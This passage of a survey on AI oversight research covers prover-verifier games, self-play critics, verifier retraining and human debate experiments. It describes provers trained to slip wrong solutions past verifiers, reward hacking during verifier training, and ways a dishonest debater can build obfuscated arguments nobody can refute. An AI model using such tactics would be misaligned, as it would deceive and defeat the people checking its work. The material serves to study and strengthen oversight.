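The same pilot also tested solutions from the training that rewarded only convincingness. The contractors' accuracy did not change significantly across rounds of that training, even though the verifiers became harder to fool. A harder-to-fool verifier is therefore not enough by itself to make solutions easier for people to judge, although the pilot's flaws apply to this comparison too.

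### Why harder to fool does not mean sound

Three attacks of at most 8,000 steps cannot establish soundness, and Kirchner and colleagues say there is no simple way to test whether a verifier would withstand every sneaky prover of the same kind. They interpret the longer attacks to mean that someone would need more computation to train a prover to fool the verifier. This is still useful, because the verifier may last long enough if an attack needs more computation than an attacker has, or more steps than a developer's own training run.

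The tests also left out some of the strongest known attacks. Every attacker learned only from the scores its solutions received. The researchers say a fuller evaluation should include attackers with access to the verifier's parameters, who could work out directly which changes to a solution would raise its score. They note that a decade of work on defending image classifiers against deliberately altered inputs had only limited success.

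*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives a more general reason to doubt that a verifier trained on examples will be sound. It describes a worst case in which one of a set of possible checking rules is right. Suppose the set has 1,000 rules and the verifier learns from at most 250 labelled pieces of reasoning. If it then accepts at least half of the reasoning that the right rule would accept, the probability that it is unsound is at least one third. To accept that much, it has to approve kinds of reasoning it has never seen, and its training examples don't show which of those are good.

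The paper also explains that an ordinary learned verifier can judge new reasoning that resembles its training examples but may fail when someone edits a proof in response to its feedback. A sneaky prover makes such edits for thousands of steps. Retraining the verifier on the resulting proofs brings its training examples closer to what the next prover will write, but doesn't ensure that they cover everything that prover could write.

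According to the same paper, a verifier that rejects all faulty reasoning is easier to learn when each problem has only a few accepted proofs. Grade-school maths may be close to that case, since Kirchner and colleagues describe its solutions as quite standardised. They tested no other dataset. A problem in research mathematics or in a large computer program can have many very different valid solutions, so the same amount of training might cover much less of what a prover could write.

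The known answers matter even more, because without them a developer would have no automatic way of knowing that a solution had fooled the verifier. Labelling the highest-scoring solutions as correct instead would train the next verifier to accept the error. Kirchner and colleagues left problems without known answers to future work, but hoped that legibility learned on problems with known answers would carry over to them.

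### Tests on code and science questions

Hammond and Adam-Day ran a similar experiment on computer programs. They took pairs of human-written solutions to Python exercises and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one of each pair. The bugs took a median of seven single-character edits, and each made the program fail at least one test. GPT-4o acted as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether a program met its specification. Over eight rounds, the researchers retrained both models on earlier conversations that had ended in a correct verdict. Like Kirchner and colleagues, they started again from the original models each round.

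Every conversation format modestly improved the verifier's average accuracy over that of a verifier trained without a prover. The largest gains, about 11%, came from letting the verifier question one prover over several turns, or question two provers that could not communicate with each other. The researchers also ran the trained models ten times on each test program and counted the programs on which the verifier was wrong every time. Most formats had far fewer of these programs than the verifier alone, and the format with two separate provers had the fewest.

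Some of the advantage came from comparison with a weak baseline, the verifier trained alone. It had started out rejecting too many programs, and training only on correct verdicts made this worse. When the researchers replaced some of its verdicts with the true answers during training, its average accuracy rose a lot. The same change reduced the number of programs on which the verifier always failed, in every arrangement. These results support the idea that interaction with a stronger model can help a weak verifier on a harder task. They are weaker evidence about how long it can resist being fooled, because the test used the provers trained alongside it, not new ones trained to defeat it.

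Newer models can resist some deception without any training of this kind. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to graduate-level science questions to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for up to 12 rounds of discussion. The prover had the right answer and instructions to argue for a different one. The verifier, which was not told about the deception, accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). When the prover was also told that its opponent was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, the verifier accepted the wrong answer in 18 of 198 runs (9.1%), but a difference that small could easily be chance.

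A prover following instructions is a much weaker opponent than one trained for thousands of steps to learn what a particular verifier accepts. The paper warns that the two percentages cover only two strategies and are not an upper limit on what an adaptive prover could achieve. The percentages are closer to the starting point of Kirchner and colleagues' experiment than to its result.

### The legibility tax

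Training a model to write solutions that others can check made it less accurate than training it only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. Their helpful prover reached about 60% accuracy on the maths problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correct answers. OpenAI described this as half of the improvement available from training for correctness alone.

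The true loss of accuracy may be smaller. The prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to convince the verifier, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this limited its accuracy. They could also have stopped the other model's training earlier, when that model was less accurate but easier to follow, for a closer comparison, but they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

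*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, which Yegon Kim and Juho Lee of KAIST in South Korea published in February 2026, uses one model, the solver, to find the answer and trains another, the translator, to explain it. The translator trained in two roles. The faithful translator had to keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier, and the sneaky translator had to convince the verifier of an incorrect answer.

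The solver and translator started from Llama-2-7b-chat (7 billion parameters) and the verifier from Qwen2-1.5B (1.5 billion), a much smaller difference in size than in OpenAI's experiment. Before training, the larger model solved 9.6% of the test problems. After training, the solver scored 57.0% and the faithful translator 56.9%, so by this measure the tax had nearly disappeared.

However, the translator's accuracy measures only how often it kept the solver's answer, which was 99.8% of the time. This is unsurprising, because its prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems. A faithful translation of a wrong solution is a clear argument for a false answer, and the user depends on the verifier to reject it.

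The 22.3% that Kim and Lee got with the older method also has more than one possible cause. They point out that their prover had no space to reason before writing its proof, which might account for much of the lost accuracy. In round 4, the sneaky prover still could not match the helpful prover's scores after eight passes through the data, and Kim and Lee stopped there. The failure could mean the verifier had become robust, or that this sneaky prover was a poor attacker.

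In the new version, the sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong proofs in round 2 than in round 1. This agrees with what Kirchner and colleagues found, and Kim and Lee interpret it as a sign of a more robust verifier. Here too the sneaky model knew the correct answer, which makes the attack easier. That is reasonable in a stress test, but it means the number of steps is not comparable with OpenAI's.

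Kim and Lee had no human test, so they judged from samples that the faithful translator's writing became shorter and more structured over eight rounds. One of those samples raises doubts about whether shorter was better. The problem is to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The faithful translator's proof from round 8 states that yesterday's number was 42, calculates today's as 3 × 42 = 126, and gives the answer as 168 without showing the sum 42 + 126 = 168. The proof from before the training was wordier and included that sum.

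The sneaky translator's proof from the same round has the same two steps and differs little from the faithful proof except in its final answer, 126. The faithful proof leaves the most important check to the reader. To tell which proof is right, the verifier has to notice that the question asks for a total and do the addition itself, or else rely on some difference in style.

Roytburg and colleagues' results also suggest that short reasoning is not necessarily legible. Of the 12 models they tested, Gemma-3-12B wrote the shortest reasoning, averaging 686 tokens (words or parts of words), but ranked seventh for how much its reasoning helped weaker models. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 tokens and ranked second. Magistral-Small tied for second-shortest and ranked last. A short explanation can be easy to read and still leave out a step that a weaker reader needs.

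There may be ways to reduce the tax without a separate translator. Yu and colleagues trained a model with a joint reward for correct answers and for reasoning that both influenced the answer and was sufficient for another model to reach it. Both properties of the reasoning improved, and accuracy did not fall. Training first on a small set of high-quality reasoning examples also helped. However, a persuasive argument for a wrong answer could also count as sufficient by their measure.

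## Verifiers retrained alongside the models they grade

Kirchner and colleagues froze each verifier while a prover trained against it, then started the next verifier from scratch. Since 2025, several groups have instead kept updating the verifier as the prover improves, in some cases at every training step. The verifier's average error rate can fall even while it accepts more wrong work, so whether its error rate falls depends partly on which errors the groups count.

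### A critic trained on planted errors

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, built the closest relative of OpenAI's sneaky prover. SPC stands for self-play critic. A sneaky model corrupts a single step of a correct solution, and a critic, which does a verifier's job here, decides whether the step is right. Both start from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so neither has an advantage in size. After some initial training on steps that people had labelled, they play a game:

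1. An open model solves a maths problem, and the researchers pick a random step from a correct solution.
2. The sneaky model chooses one of five types of error and rewrites the step to include it.
3. The open model finishes the problem several times from the original step and several times from the rewritten one. The rewritten step counts as wrong only if the original leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the rewritten one never does.
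4. The critic reads the problem, the earlier steps and the rewritten step, then writes a short critique and a verdict.
5. If the critic catches the error, it earns +1 and the sneaky model earns −1. If it misses the error, the rewards are reversed. The sneaky model also loses if its step fails the test in step 3.

That test replaces a human label and keeps the sneaky model from being rewarded for harmless changes. Without the penalty for harmless steps, the share of the sneaky model's steps that derailed the solver fell from 21.5% before training to 12.1% after. But the test measures harm, which is slightly different from falsehood. If the solver recovers from a false step, the critic never trains on that step.

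Chen and colleagues tested the critic on three sets of solution steps that people had marked as right or wrong. Half the steps in each set were wrong. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Before the game | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, average accuracy | 70.8 | 76.8 | 77.7 |
| PRM800K, average accuracy | 71.0 | 72.8 | 75.8 |
| PRM800K, wrong steps caught | 74.2 | 86.1 | 76.9 |
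| PRM800K, correct steps accepted | 67.8 | 59.4 | 74.8 |
| DeltaBench, average accuracy | 54.9 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| DeltaBench, wrong steps caught | 64.0 | 49.3 | 52.8 |
| DeltaBench, correct steps accepted | 45.9 | 68.4 | 68.2 |

The average error rate fell on all three. On DeltaBench, though, the share of wrong steps that the critic accepted rose from 36.0% to 47.2%, and the average improved only because the critic rejected fewer correct steps. That rise may be partly because the critic trained on short solutions, while DeltaBench contains the long, rambling reasoning of models such as DeepSeek's R1. On PRM800K, the critic accepted 25.8% of wrong steps before the game, far fewer partway through, and 23.1% after it.

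The critic became harder for the sneaky model to fool. After one round of training, the sneaky model got 32.5% of its harmful steps past the original critic but only 13.2% past the updated one. When the researchers used games between the sneaky model and the updated critic to produce data for the next round, the critic's ProcessBench score unexpectedly dropped from 76.8% to 72.0%. They suspect overfitting, since a critic that nearly always wins learns little from the game. They reached 77.7% by pairing the sneaky model with the original critic instead and retraining that critic on the data from both rounds.

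At first, OpenAI's sneaky provers kept training until they beat the verifier. SPC had the opposite problem. Its attacker trained on a batch of recorded games and then stopped, so the 13.2% comes from a fairly weak attacker. Chen and colleagues measured attackers only against the first two critics, so it is unknown how often a new attacker could fool the final critic.

### DeepSeek's second check on a proof grader

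Many proofs have no final answer that a program could check against a known one. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier to read whole proofs. It lists the faults it finds and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. For training data, the researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the mathematicians' score.

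This reward depends only on the score, so a verifier that gives a bad proof a score of 0 earns full reward even if the fault it describes does not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore added a second check, called meta-verification. Mathematicians rated the verifier's analyses, and a second model learned from these ratings to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the second model's rating, so a correct score based on an invented fault could earn nothing.

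The second check made the verifier's analyses more reliable, raising their average quality from 0.85 to 0.96, but did not improve the verifier's accuracy in predicting scores. The second model produced both figures, and the verifier had been trained to raise that model's ratings, so reward hacking could account for some of the increase.

As the prover improved, its proofs became too hard for people to grade quickly. Shao and colleagues replaced the mathematicians with extra computation:

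1. The verifier writes many independent analyses of each proof.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, the model runs the second check several times and keeps the analysis if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, that score becomes the label. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to mathematicians.

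This works because finding a fault is harder than confirming one that someone else has pointed out. Repeated reading also helps because the verifier writes its analyses partly at random, whereas a network that gives the same score every time would gain nothing from it. If a single analysis has a 5% chance of catching a particular flaw, 64 independent analyses all miss it with probability 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. But analyses by one model tend to miss the same flaws. If the model cannot recognise a certain kind of flaw, it will miss it in all 64 analyses and label the proof as perfect, and training on that label will teach the next verifier to accept similar proofs.

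This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues checked some of its labels and found that they agreed well with the experts' judgements.

The prover must also grade its own proofs. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment, which must match the verifier's verdict and describe real faults. If the prover writes a fatally flawed proof and admits the flaw, it can earn 0.24. If it claims the proof is perfect and the verifier catches the flaw, it earns nothing. But if the verifier misses the flaw, the same claim can earn the full reward of 1. Admitting an error is therefore better only when the verifier is likely to catch it.

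The verifier in this system is not weaker than the prover. In each round, the prover starts from the verifier's weights, and the next verifier starts from a model that can both write and check proofs. The verifier's advantage comes from checking the same proof many times.

On the hardest problems, the system kept revising its proofs until one passed all 64 analyses or it ran out of rounds. Mathematicians then graded the best proof for each problem. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition, where it scored 118 out of 120 and the best human scored 90. The proofs of the solved problems had passed all 64 analyses, and on the others the prover usually identified real faults in its own work. This suggests that the final verifier rarely accepted a bad proof after 64 analyses, but the sample is small.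 Shao and colleagues do not report how often the verifier accepted bad proofs in each round, so it may have improved or only kept pace with the prover.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, tried a similar second check with less success. In their system, one copy of Qwen3-8B (the prover) solves a problem, another copy (the verifier) criticises the solution, and the prover revises it, for up to 20 rounds. With an untrained verifier, the scores kept rising but accuracy did not improve, even though the prover had not been trained against the verifier. The second check, in which GPT-5.2 graded the verifier's criticism during training, had little effect. This is only a rough test of DeepSeek's method, since GPT-5.2 stood in for a specially trained model.

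Wu and Raghunathan had more success with reference solutions. A model that cannot find a flaw on its own often can when it compares the attempt with a correct solution. They trained the verifier to give the same feedback without seeing the reference. After this training, the solutions it accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct at any given acceptance rate.

Even small verifiers benefited from training. The 8-billion-parameter prover ended up solving 26.4% of a set of hard maths problems when guided by a trained verifier with 4 billion parameters, almost as many as with a trained verifier of its own size (27.4%). A trained verifier with 1.7 billion parameters did about as well as an untrained one with 8 billion.

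### What happens when the verifier stays frozen

Freezing the verifier while leaving the rest of the training unchanged isolates the effect of updating it. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, in a setting without known answers, with Qwen3-4B-Base as both prover and verifier.

The model answers each problem 64 times, and its confidence is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. If at least 60% agree, the prover and verifier roles both train on the most common answer as if it were correct. If fewer than 40% agree, the verifier substitutes each of the five most common answers back into the problem and checks it eight times. The most common answer that passes more than half of its checks becomes the label, and if none passes, the model skips the problem. Between 40% and 60%, checking adds almost nothing, so only the prover trains,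 using the most common answer.

With a frozen verifier, the combined rate of false acceptances and false rejections climbed above 35% as the prover improved, but it fell when the verifier was updated. On problems from AIME 2025, a difficult American school competition, the prover got 18.2% right on a single attempt when the verifier was updated and 9.8% when it was frozen. The frozen verifier would have judged any given answer as well as before, but its error rate rose because the prover was giving it different answers.

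Li and colleagues also penalised the verifier more for accepting a wrong answer than for rejecting a right one, but this lowered its false-positive ratio only to about 0.6. The ratio could mean the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts or the share of its errors that are false acceptances, and neither would be reassuring for anyone who needs soundness.

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer failure, also in training without known answers, called the consensus trap. A model rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer becomes more uniform, and when the majority is wrong, it repeats the mistake with growing confidence. In an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80% during this kind of training.

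To fix this, they have the model check up to eight of the solutions that reached the majority answer, and drop the problem unless more than half pass. For training the verifier, they label the majority answer correct and the rarest answer incorrect. These labels are sometimes wrong, but they are right often enough for the verifier to learn from them. The share of wrong answers it filtered out rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, with no rise in false rejections, which stayed at only about 5% of correct answers. The accuracy of the remaining labels rose from 75% to 88%.

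Freezing the verifier removed most of the benefit. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the prover's first attempts were 69.0% correct with an updated verifier and 64.6% with a frozen one. Letting the prover revise solutions that the verifier had rejected raised accuracy to 71.9% with the updated verifier but left it at 64.6% with the frozen one.

The verifier's improvement transferred unevenly to other models and subjects. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in judging its own solutions rose from 54.0% to 86.5% on MATH500 and from 35.7% to 58.4% on graduate-level science questions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on the science questions fell from 56.9% to 55.2%.

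Retraining can also ruin a verifier. When Pan and colleagues combined majority labels with an existing method for training a model to check and revise its work, the verifier learned to reject almost every answer, correct or wrong, and the prover's accuracy then collapsed. The wrong answers in the verifier's training data were much more varied than the correct ones, so it learned far more about what to reject. Pan and colleagues avoided this by training on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers and using a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

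The experiments so far compare an updated verifier with one that gets no training. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which solutions the verifier trains on. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and to score them in pairs, using test cases to determine which programs were correct. One version trained by scoring the programs it was currently writing, while the other scored programs the original model had written before training began. Each trained model then wrote 16 programs per problem and used its own comparisons to choose one. The version trained on current programs did better on all three coding benchmarks. These results depend on skill in both writing and choosing programs, so they do not give the verifier's error rate.

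Scoring in pairs matters because models tend to overrate solutions they see one at a time. For one problem, only one of 16 programs was correct. Scoring each program alone, the model gave the correct one 8 out of 10 and an incorrect one 10. When it compared programs directly, it picked the correct one. On one version of the LiveCodeBench coding test, a model trained with pairs reached 53.9% accuracy, compared with 47.4% for a model trained to score programs one at a time.

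Singh and colleagues also found two ways for a model to raise its reward without improving. First, the verifier could give every program a score of 0.5, which always gets half the maximum reward if the reward is 1 minus the distance from the truth. They therefore gave no reward for scores more than 0.2 from the truth. Second, because the same model wrote and graded the programs, it could write empty or obviously broken ones and then be rewarded for recognising them as wrong. To stop this, they trained the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program. The drawback is that the verifier never trains on cases where every candidate is wrong, which are common on hard problems.

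A frozen verifier is much less of a risk when the prover gains nothing by fooling it. Wu and Raghunathan froze their trained verifier and kept training the prover with its feedback, but based the reward on the known answers instead of the verifier's judgment. Bad feedback might still have wasted an attempt, but the prover's first-attempt accuracy on hard problems rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, even though ordinary training had stopped helping.

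### When the verifier's decisions change what it sees

A verifier's decisions influence what the prover writes next, so testing the verifier on a fixed set of solutions can miss some of its errors. *Verify to Amplify*, the March 2026 paper on verifiers that learn from their mistakes, analyses a verifier that checks reasoning one step at a time. The prover proposes a step and moves on if the verifier accepts it. Otherwise, the prover tries again and may take the rejection into account.

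This arrangement can make a poor prover very good. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the prover gets each one right half the time. Without a verifier, it writes a fully correct solution less than once in a million attempts. With a perfect verifier, it needs about two tries per step. But a learned verifier makes mistakes, and each mistake can lead the prover to take steps it would not otherwise have taken.

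*Verify to Amplify* uses a specially constructed prover to show how bad this can be. The prover normally proposes ordinary steps, but after the verifier rejects a correct one, it often proposes a particular bad step. A perfect verifier never rejects a correct step, so recordings of the prover working with a perfect verifier almost never include the bad one. A new verifier trained on those recordings will sooner or later reject a correct step. When the prover then proposes the bad step, the verifier has not learned that it is bad.

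The paper compares error rates in terms of m, the number of training examples, and d, the VC dimension, which measures how complex the verifier's possible rules are. In the worst case, a verifier trained on recordings has a false-acceptance rate at least on the order of d/m, unless it rejects a substantial share of correct reasoning. A verifier trained on its own interactions with the prover can reach about 1/m, apart from logarithmic factors. With d = 100 and m = 10,000, the rates are roughly 1% and 0.01%, ignoring constants.

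For this reason, the paper's guarantee applies to the prover and verifier together. It limits how often the pair gives a wrong solution to a new problem, including solutions the prover writes because of the verifier's own decisions. It also limits how often the pair answers "I don't know". The limit on wrong solutions depends on how many false acceptances the verifier can make while learning, and the limit on "I don't know" answers also depends on how many false rejections it can make.

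The paper also shows that the limit on the verifier's mistakes falls sharply if it may accept bad reasoning once while learning, rather than never. With 1,024 candidate rules, the limit drops from 1,023 to 44.

These limits hold for any sequence of solutions, even one chosen by a deceptive prover, but only if one of the candidate rules is perfect and an expert reveals the first wrong step after each verdict. The guarantee for the combined system also assumes a fixed prover, which may react to rejections as long as its way of reacting doesn't change. A prover in training keeps changing, so it doesn't meet this assumption.

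### Accidental errors and rewarded deception

The provers in these experiments had different incentives. Singh and colleagues, like Wu and Raghunathan, rewarded their provers only for solutions that passed tests or matched known answers, so the provers' errors were accidental. In the experiments by Li and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues, a prover could earn reward for a wrong answer, but only if that answer became the label. DeepSeek's prover was closer to a deceiver, since it earned whatever score the verifier gave its proof. It wasn't told to write false proofs, but reinforcement learning would have favoured any that the verifier scored highly. Only SPC's sneaky model was rewarded specifically for errors that the verifier missed.

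A frozen verifier that falls behind a prover rewarded only for correct answers will probably do no better against one rewarded for fooling it. A low error rate against the first kind of prover is less likely to carry over to the second, because a prover rewarded for deception will move towards the mistakes that the verifier misses.

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, roughly what Pan and colleagues achieved. If 70% of a prover's answers are correct, about 82% of the accepted answers are correct, so the verifier is a useful filter. If the prover then learns to make only errors that the verifier misses, while being wrong just as often, that share drops to 69%, slightly below the 70% with no verifier.

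A verifier that resists deception can still miss accidental errors. After SPC's first round, the critic missed 13.2% of the errors that the sneaky model planted and 50.7% of the natural errors in DeltaBench. The two sets differ in style and probably in difficulty, which could also help explain the gap. But a developer who had measured only the planted errors would have greatly overestimated the critic's reliability on other models' reasoning.

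## Debates in which nobody could find the flaw

A developer who knows the correct answer can usually show a verifier which step it should have rejected. In 2019 and 2020, however, a team at OpenAI ran debates between people and found arguments whose conclusions both debaters knew were false, though neither could say which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in *Debate update* in December 2020 and said they had no fix for it.

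The team tested Irving and colleagues' debate proposal with people in all the roles. Two people who knew some physics stood in for the powerful systems, and someone who knew less was the judge. If an expert can reliably mislead a layperson under a set of rules, a model trained under those rules may well learn to do so.

### The physics debates

In early 2020, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, reported on the first six months. They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same. Floating ice displaces its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing.)

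One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse answer and could be as devious as they liked. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and choose an answer. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time, because an honest debater should have a large and obvious advantage if the method works.

The questions had to be ones that the debaters understood well but attentive judges still got wrong. A question about slinkies, the coiled spring toys, didn't qualify because none of the debaters could find a good explanation of why a slinky behaves as it does in videos.

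Finding suitable judges was also hard. Workers hired online tended to rush or reason poorly, so the team began screening them. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics requirement made it likely that the debate questions would be hard for them.

### Tricks that new rules stopped

At first the debaters took turns writing short messages. This did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate and could question the debaters. The dishonest debater could usually avoid committing to a clear position. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the answer would change if the ice froze unevenly. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked what "density varying" meant, and added a new question to take control of the conversation.

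Barnes and colleagues replaced free text with a structured format:

1. Each debater supports their answer with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters altogether.
2. Each debater raises objections to the other's claims.
3. Each debater concedes or contests every objection they have received.
4. The debaters start a new round about one contested objection and nothing else.
5. When they reach a limit on the number of rounds, or have no contested objections left, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

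The judge then has to settle only one narrow claim. However, shorter text left more room for ambiguity. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that does not make the water spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but there is no increase. The debater could switch to whichever meaning suited the step being challenged.

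The team responded by adding cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment the opponent made the claim. The copy has no information about which step will later be attacked, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. If its answers are consistent, the honest debater attacks the step they make false, and if they contradict each other, the honest debater shows both to the judge. Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the human debaters used substitutes, such as going back to an earlier round when an answer surprised them.

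A debater can also mislead with only true claims by setting up the problem wrongly, so the team added a question to every round: given all the claims made here, which answer is better? The honest debater could contest that question instead of a particular claim.

A dishonest debater could also stall by repeatedly steering the debate into side issues that settled nothing. Under a later rule, a debater had to give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. As Barnes explained in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can do this several times and still come out ahead, because exposing the mistake wins back more points than they gave up. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument has no mistake to expose, so they only lose points.

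### An argument that neither side could fault

All these rules rely on the honest debater knowing what to object to. If nobody can show a flaw in an argument, it counts as correct under the format.

Barnes played both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. It seemed to show that the pressure was higher in one pipe, so water from that pipe should go further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong, but she could not find the mistake.

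The perpetual motion argument might have persuaded a judge anyway. But the judge would then have been weighing two large arguments against each other. The structured format was meant to avoid this, because a layperson often can't do it.

Barnes and Christiano define an obfuscated argument as one that is invalid because of a small number of flawed steps, but so large that no simple search is likely to find any of them. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

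The difficulty is that some honest arguments look the same:

| | Obfuscated argument | Matching honest argument |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | False, and both debaters know it | True, and both debaters know it |
| Flawed steps | A few, enough to make it invalid | None, though a few would make it invalid |
| Size | Too large to find a flaw by simple search | Also too large |
| The opponent's reply | "There is a flaw, but I can't say where" | The same words, said dishonestly |
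| A step picked for checking | Almost always correct | Always correct |

The honest debater must also be unable to convince the judge that any flaw would have been found by now. That claim may be false, the debater may not know whether it is true, or the debater may know it only from long experience and have no argument for it.

### How to build one without knowing where the flaw is

An obfuscated argument takes no special knowledge to write. To defend a claim S, a debater can pick a related statement P that must be true if S is true and has about an even chance of being true if S is false. The argument for S has two steps: P is true, and if P is true, so is S.

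If S is true, both steps are true. If S is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on P. If P is false, the first step is false and the second is true, because an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If P is true, the second step is false. The debater doesn't know which step is false, and neither does an equally well-informed opponent.

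The debater can then defend each of the two steps in the same way, which gives four steps, then eight. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps. If S was false, exactly one of them is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them. Barnes and Christiano work through the first two rounds in formal logic and point out that the process can continue to any depth.

In an ordinary debate, the statements also need to sound like something an honest debater would say, and each should be substantial enough to help the argument if it is false and goes unchallenged. After enough repetitions, either the debater is defending something that happens to be true, or they have collected so many useful false assumptions that almost any conclusion follows.

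Barnes and colleagues describe a related trick with counting. In the earlier example of counting primes, the opponent always knew which half of the range had the false count. Suppose instead that both debaters know the true total but can count exactly only within small ranges and have to estimate larger ones. The dishonest debater claims a total that is 8 too high. They estimate each half and spread the excess evenly, so each half is about 4 too high, and the opponent's estimate is too rough to detect the difference. Ten such splits produce 1,024 pieces with only about 8 errors among them. An opponent who has to guess at every split has less than a 1% chance of ending up at an error.

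Obfuscated arguments differ from the solutions written by OpenAI's sneaky provers. A better reader could usually find the error in those solutions, and a developer could use them to train the verifier. A debater who makes an obfuscated argument doesn't know where the flaw is, so the judge couldn't find it even if the debater admitted everything it knew. A developer who knows the right answer could still label the whole argument as wrong, but the verifier couldn't tell it apart from honest arguments with the same structure. Training on such labels would probably just teach the verifier to distrust long arguments.

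### The factoring example

Some tests can show that a number is composite (not prime) without finding any of its factors. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1, by Fermat's little theorem. The remainder is 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, a more reliable version of this test, is fast even on numbers with hundreds of digits. Factoring such numbers can be far harder, and no known algorithm for ordinary computers does it in polynomial time.

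Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, has any prime factors. The honest debater reports that a primality test finds the number composite, and gives a proof that the test is always right when it does so. The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

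The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but the dishonest debater has chosen X so that the two are about equally likely to be the false one. If the honest debater objects to one, the dishonest debater splits that range in two and makes the same pair of claims again. Each split halves what is left, so an honest debater who could always pick a range that contains a factor would find the factor after about 2,000 splits at most. Refuting the argument is therefore as hard as factoring the number.

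The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest argument, saying that the long proof that the test works must contain a mistake, but that they can't say where. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe the problem as an imbalance of effort, in which the dishonest debater's strategy takes little computation while the honest debater can win only by solving an intractable problem.

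Barnes and Christiano warn that this example is too simple, and they don't think it would defeat a real debate. The two arguments look nothing alike, and the honest debater could probably convince the judge that checking the primality proof is much easier than factoring, so if nobody can find a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one. Failing to find a factor isn't similar evidence that none exists. They expect the real trouble to come from arguments where this difference is harder to see.

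### Why spot checks barely help

Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, one of which is false, and the judge has time to check 50 of them at random. The chance of finding the false step is 50/1,024, or about 5%. An honest argument of the same length passes this check every time. If the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be honest or flawed, 50 successful checks lower the probability that it is flawed only from 50% to about 49%. For a 95% chance of finding the false step, the judge would have to check 973 steps. A debate that follows one random path down to a single step finds the false one about once in a thousand times.

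A judge cannot solve this by choosing the steps more cleverly. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) proved a limit for arguments in which all n steps must be true. If the judge can check m steps, then however the judge chooses them, there is some step that, if it alone is false, changes the probability of accepting the argument by at most m/n compared with when every step is true. This holds even if the judge sees the whole argument, chooses each check in light of the earlier ones and has help from an honest debater. The proof assumes that the steps are all different questions and that the judge can learn about them only by checking them one at a time.

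An argument that can survive a few mistakes is much easier to check. In an example from the same paper, someone defends a claim by saying that two thirds of the published studies support it, when a bare majority would be enough. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the studies must be misreported, which is a quarter of those said to support it. Each random check of a supporting study has at least a 25% chance of exposing a lie, and ten checks have about a 94% chance. But if only 50 of 99 studies are said to support the claim, a single misreported one can overturn the majority, and the judge may have to check all 50.

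### How strong is the evidence from physics?

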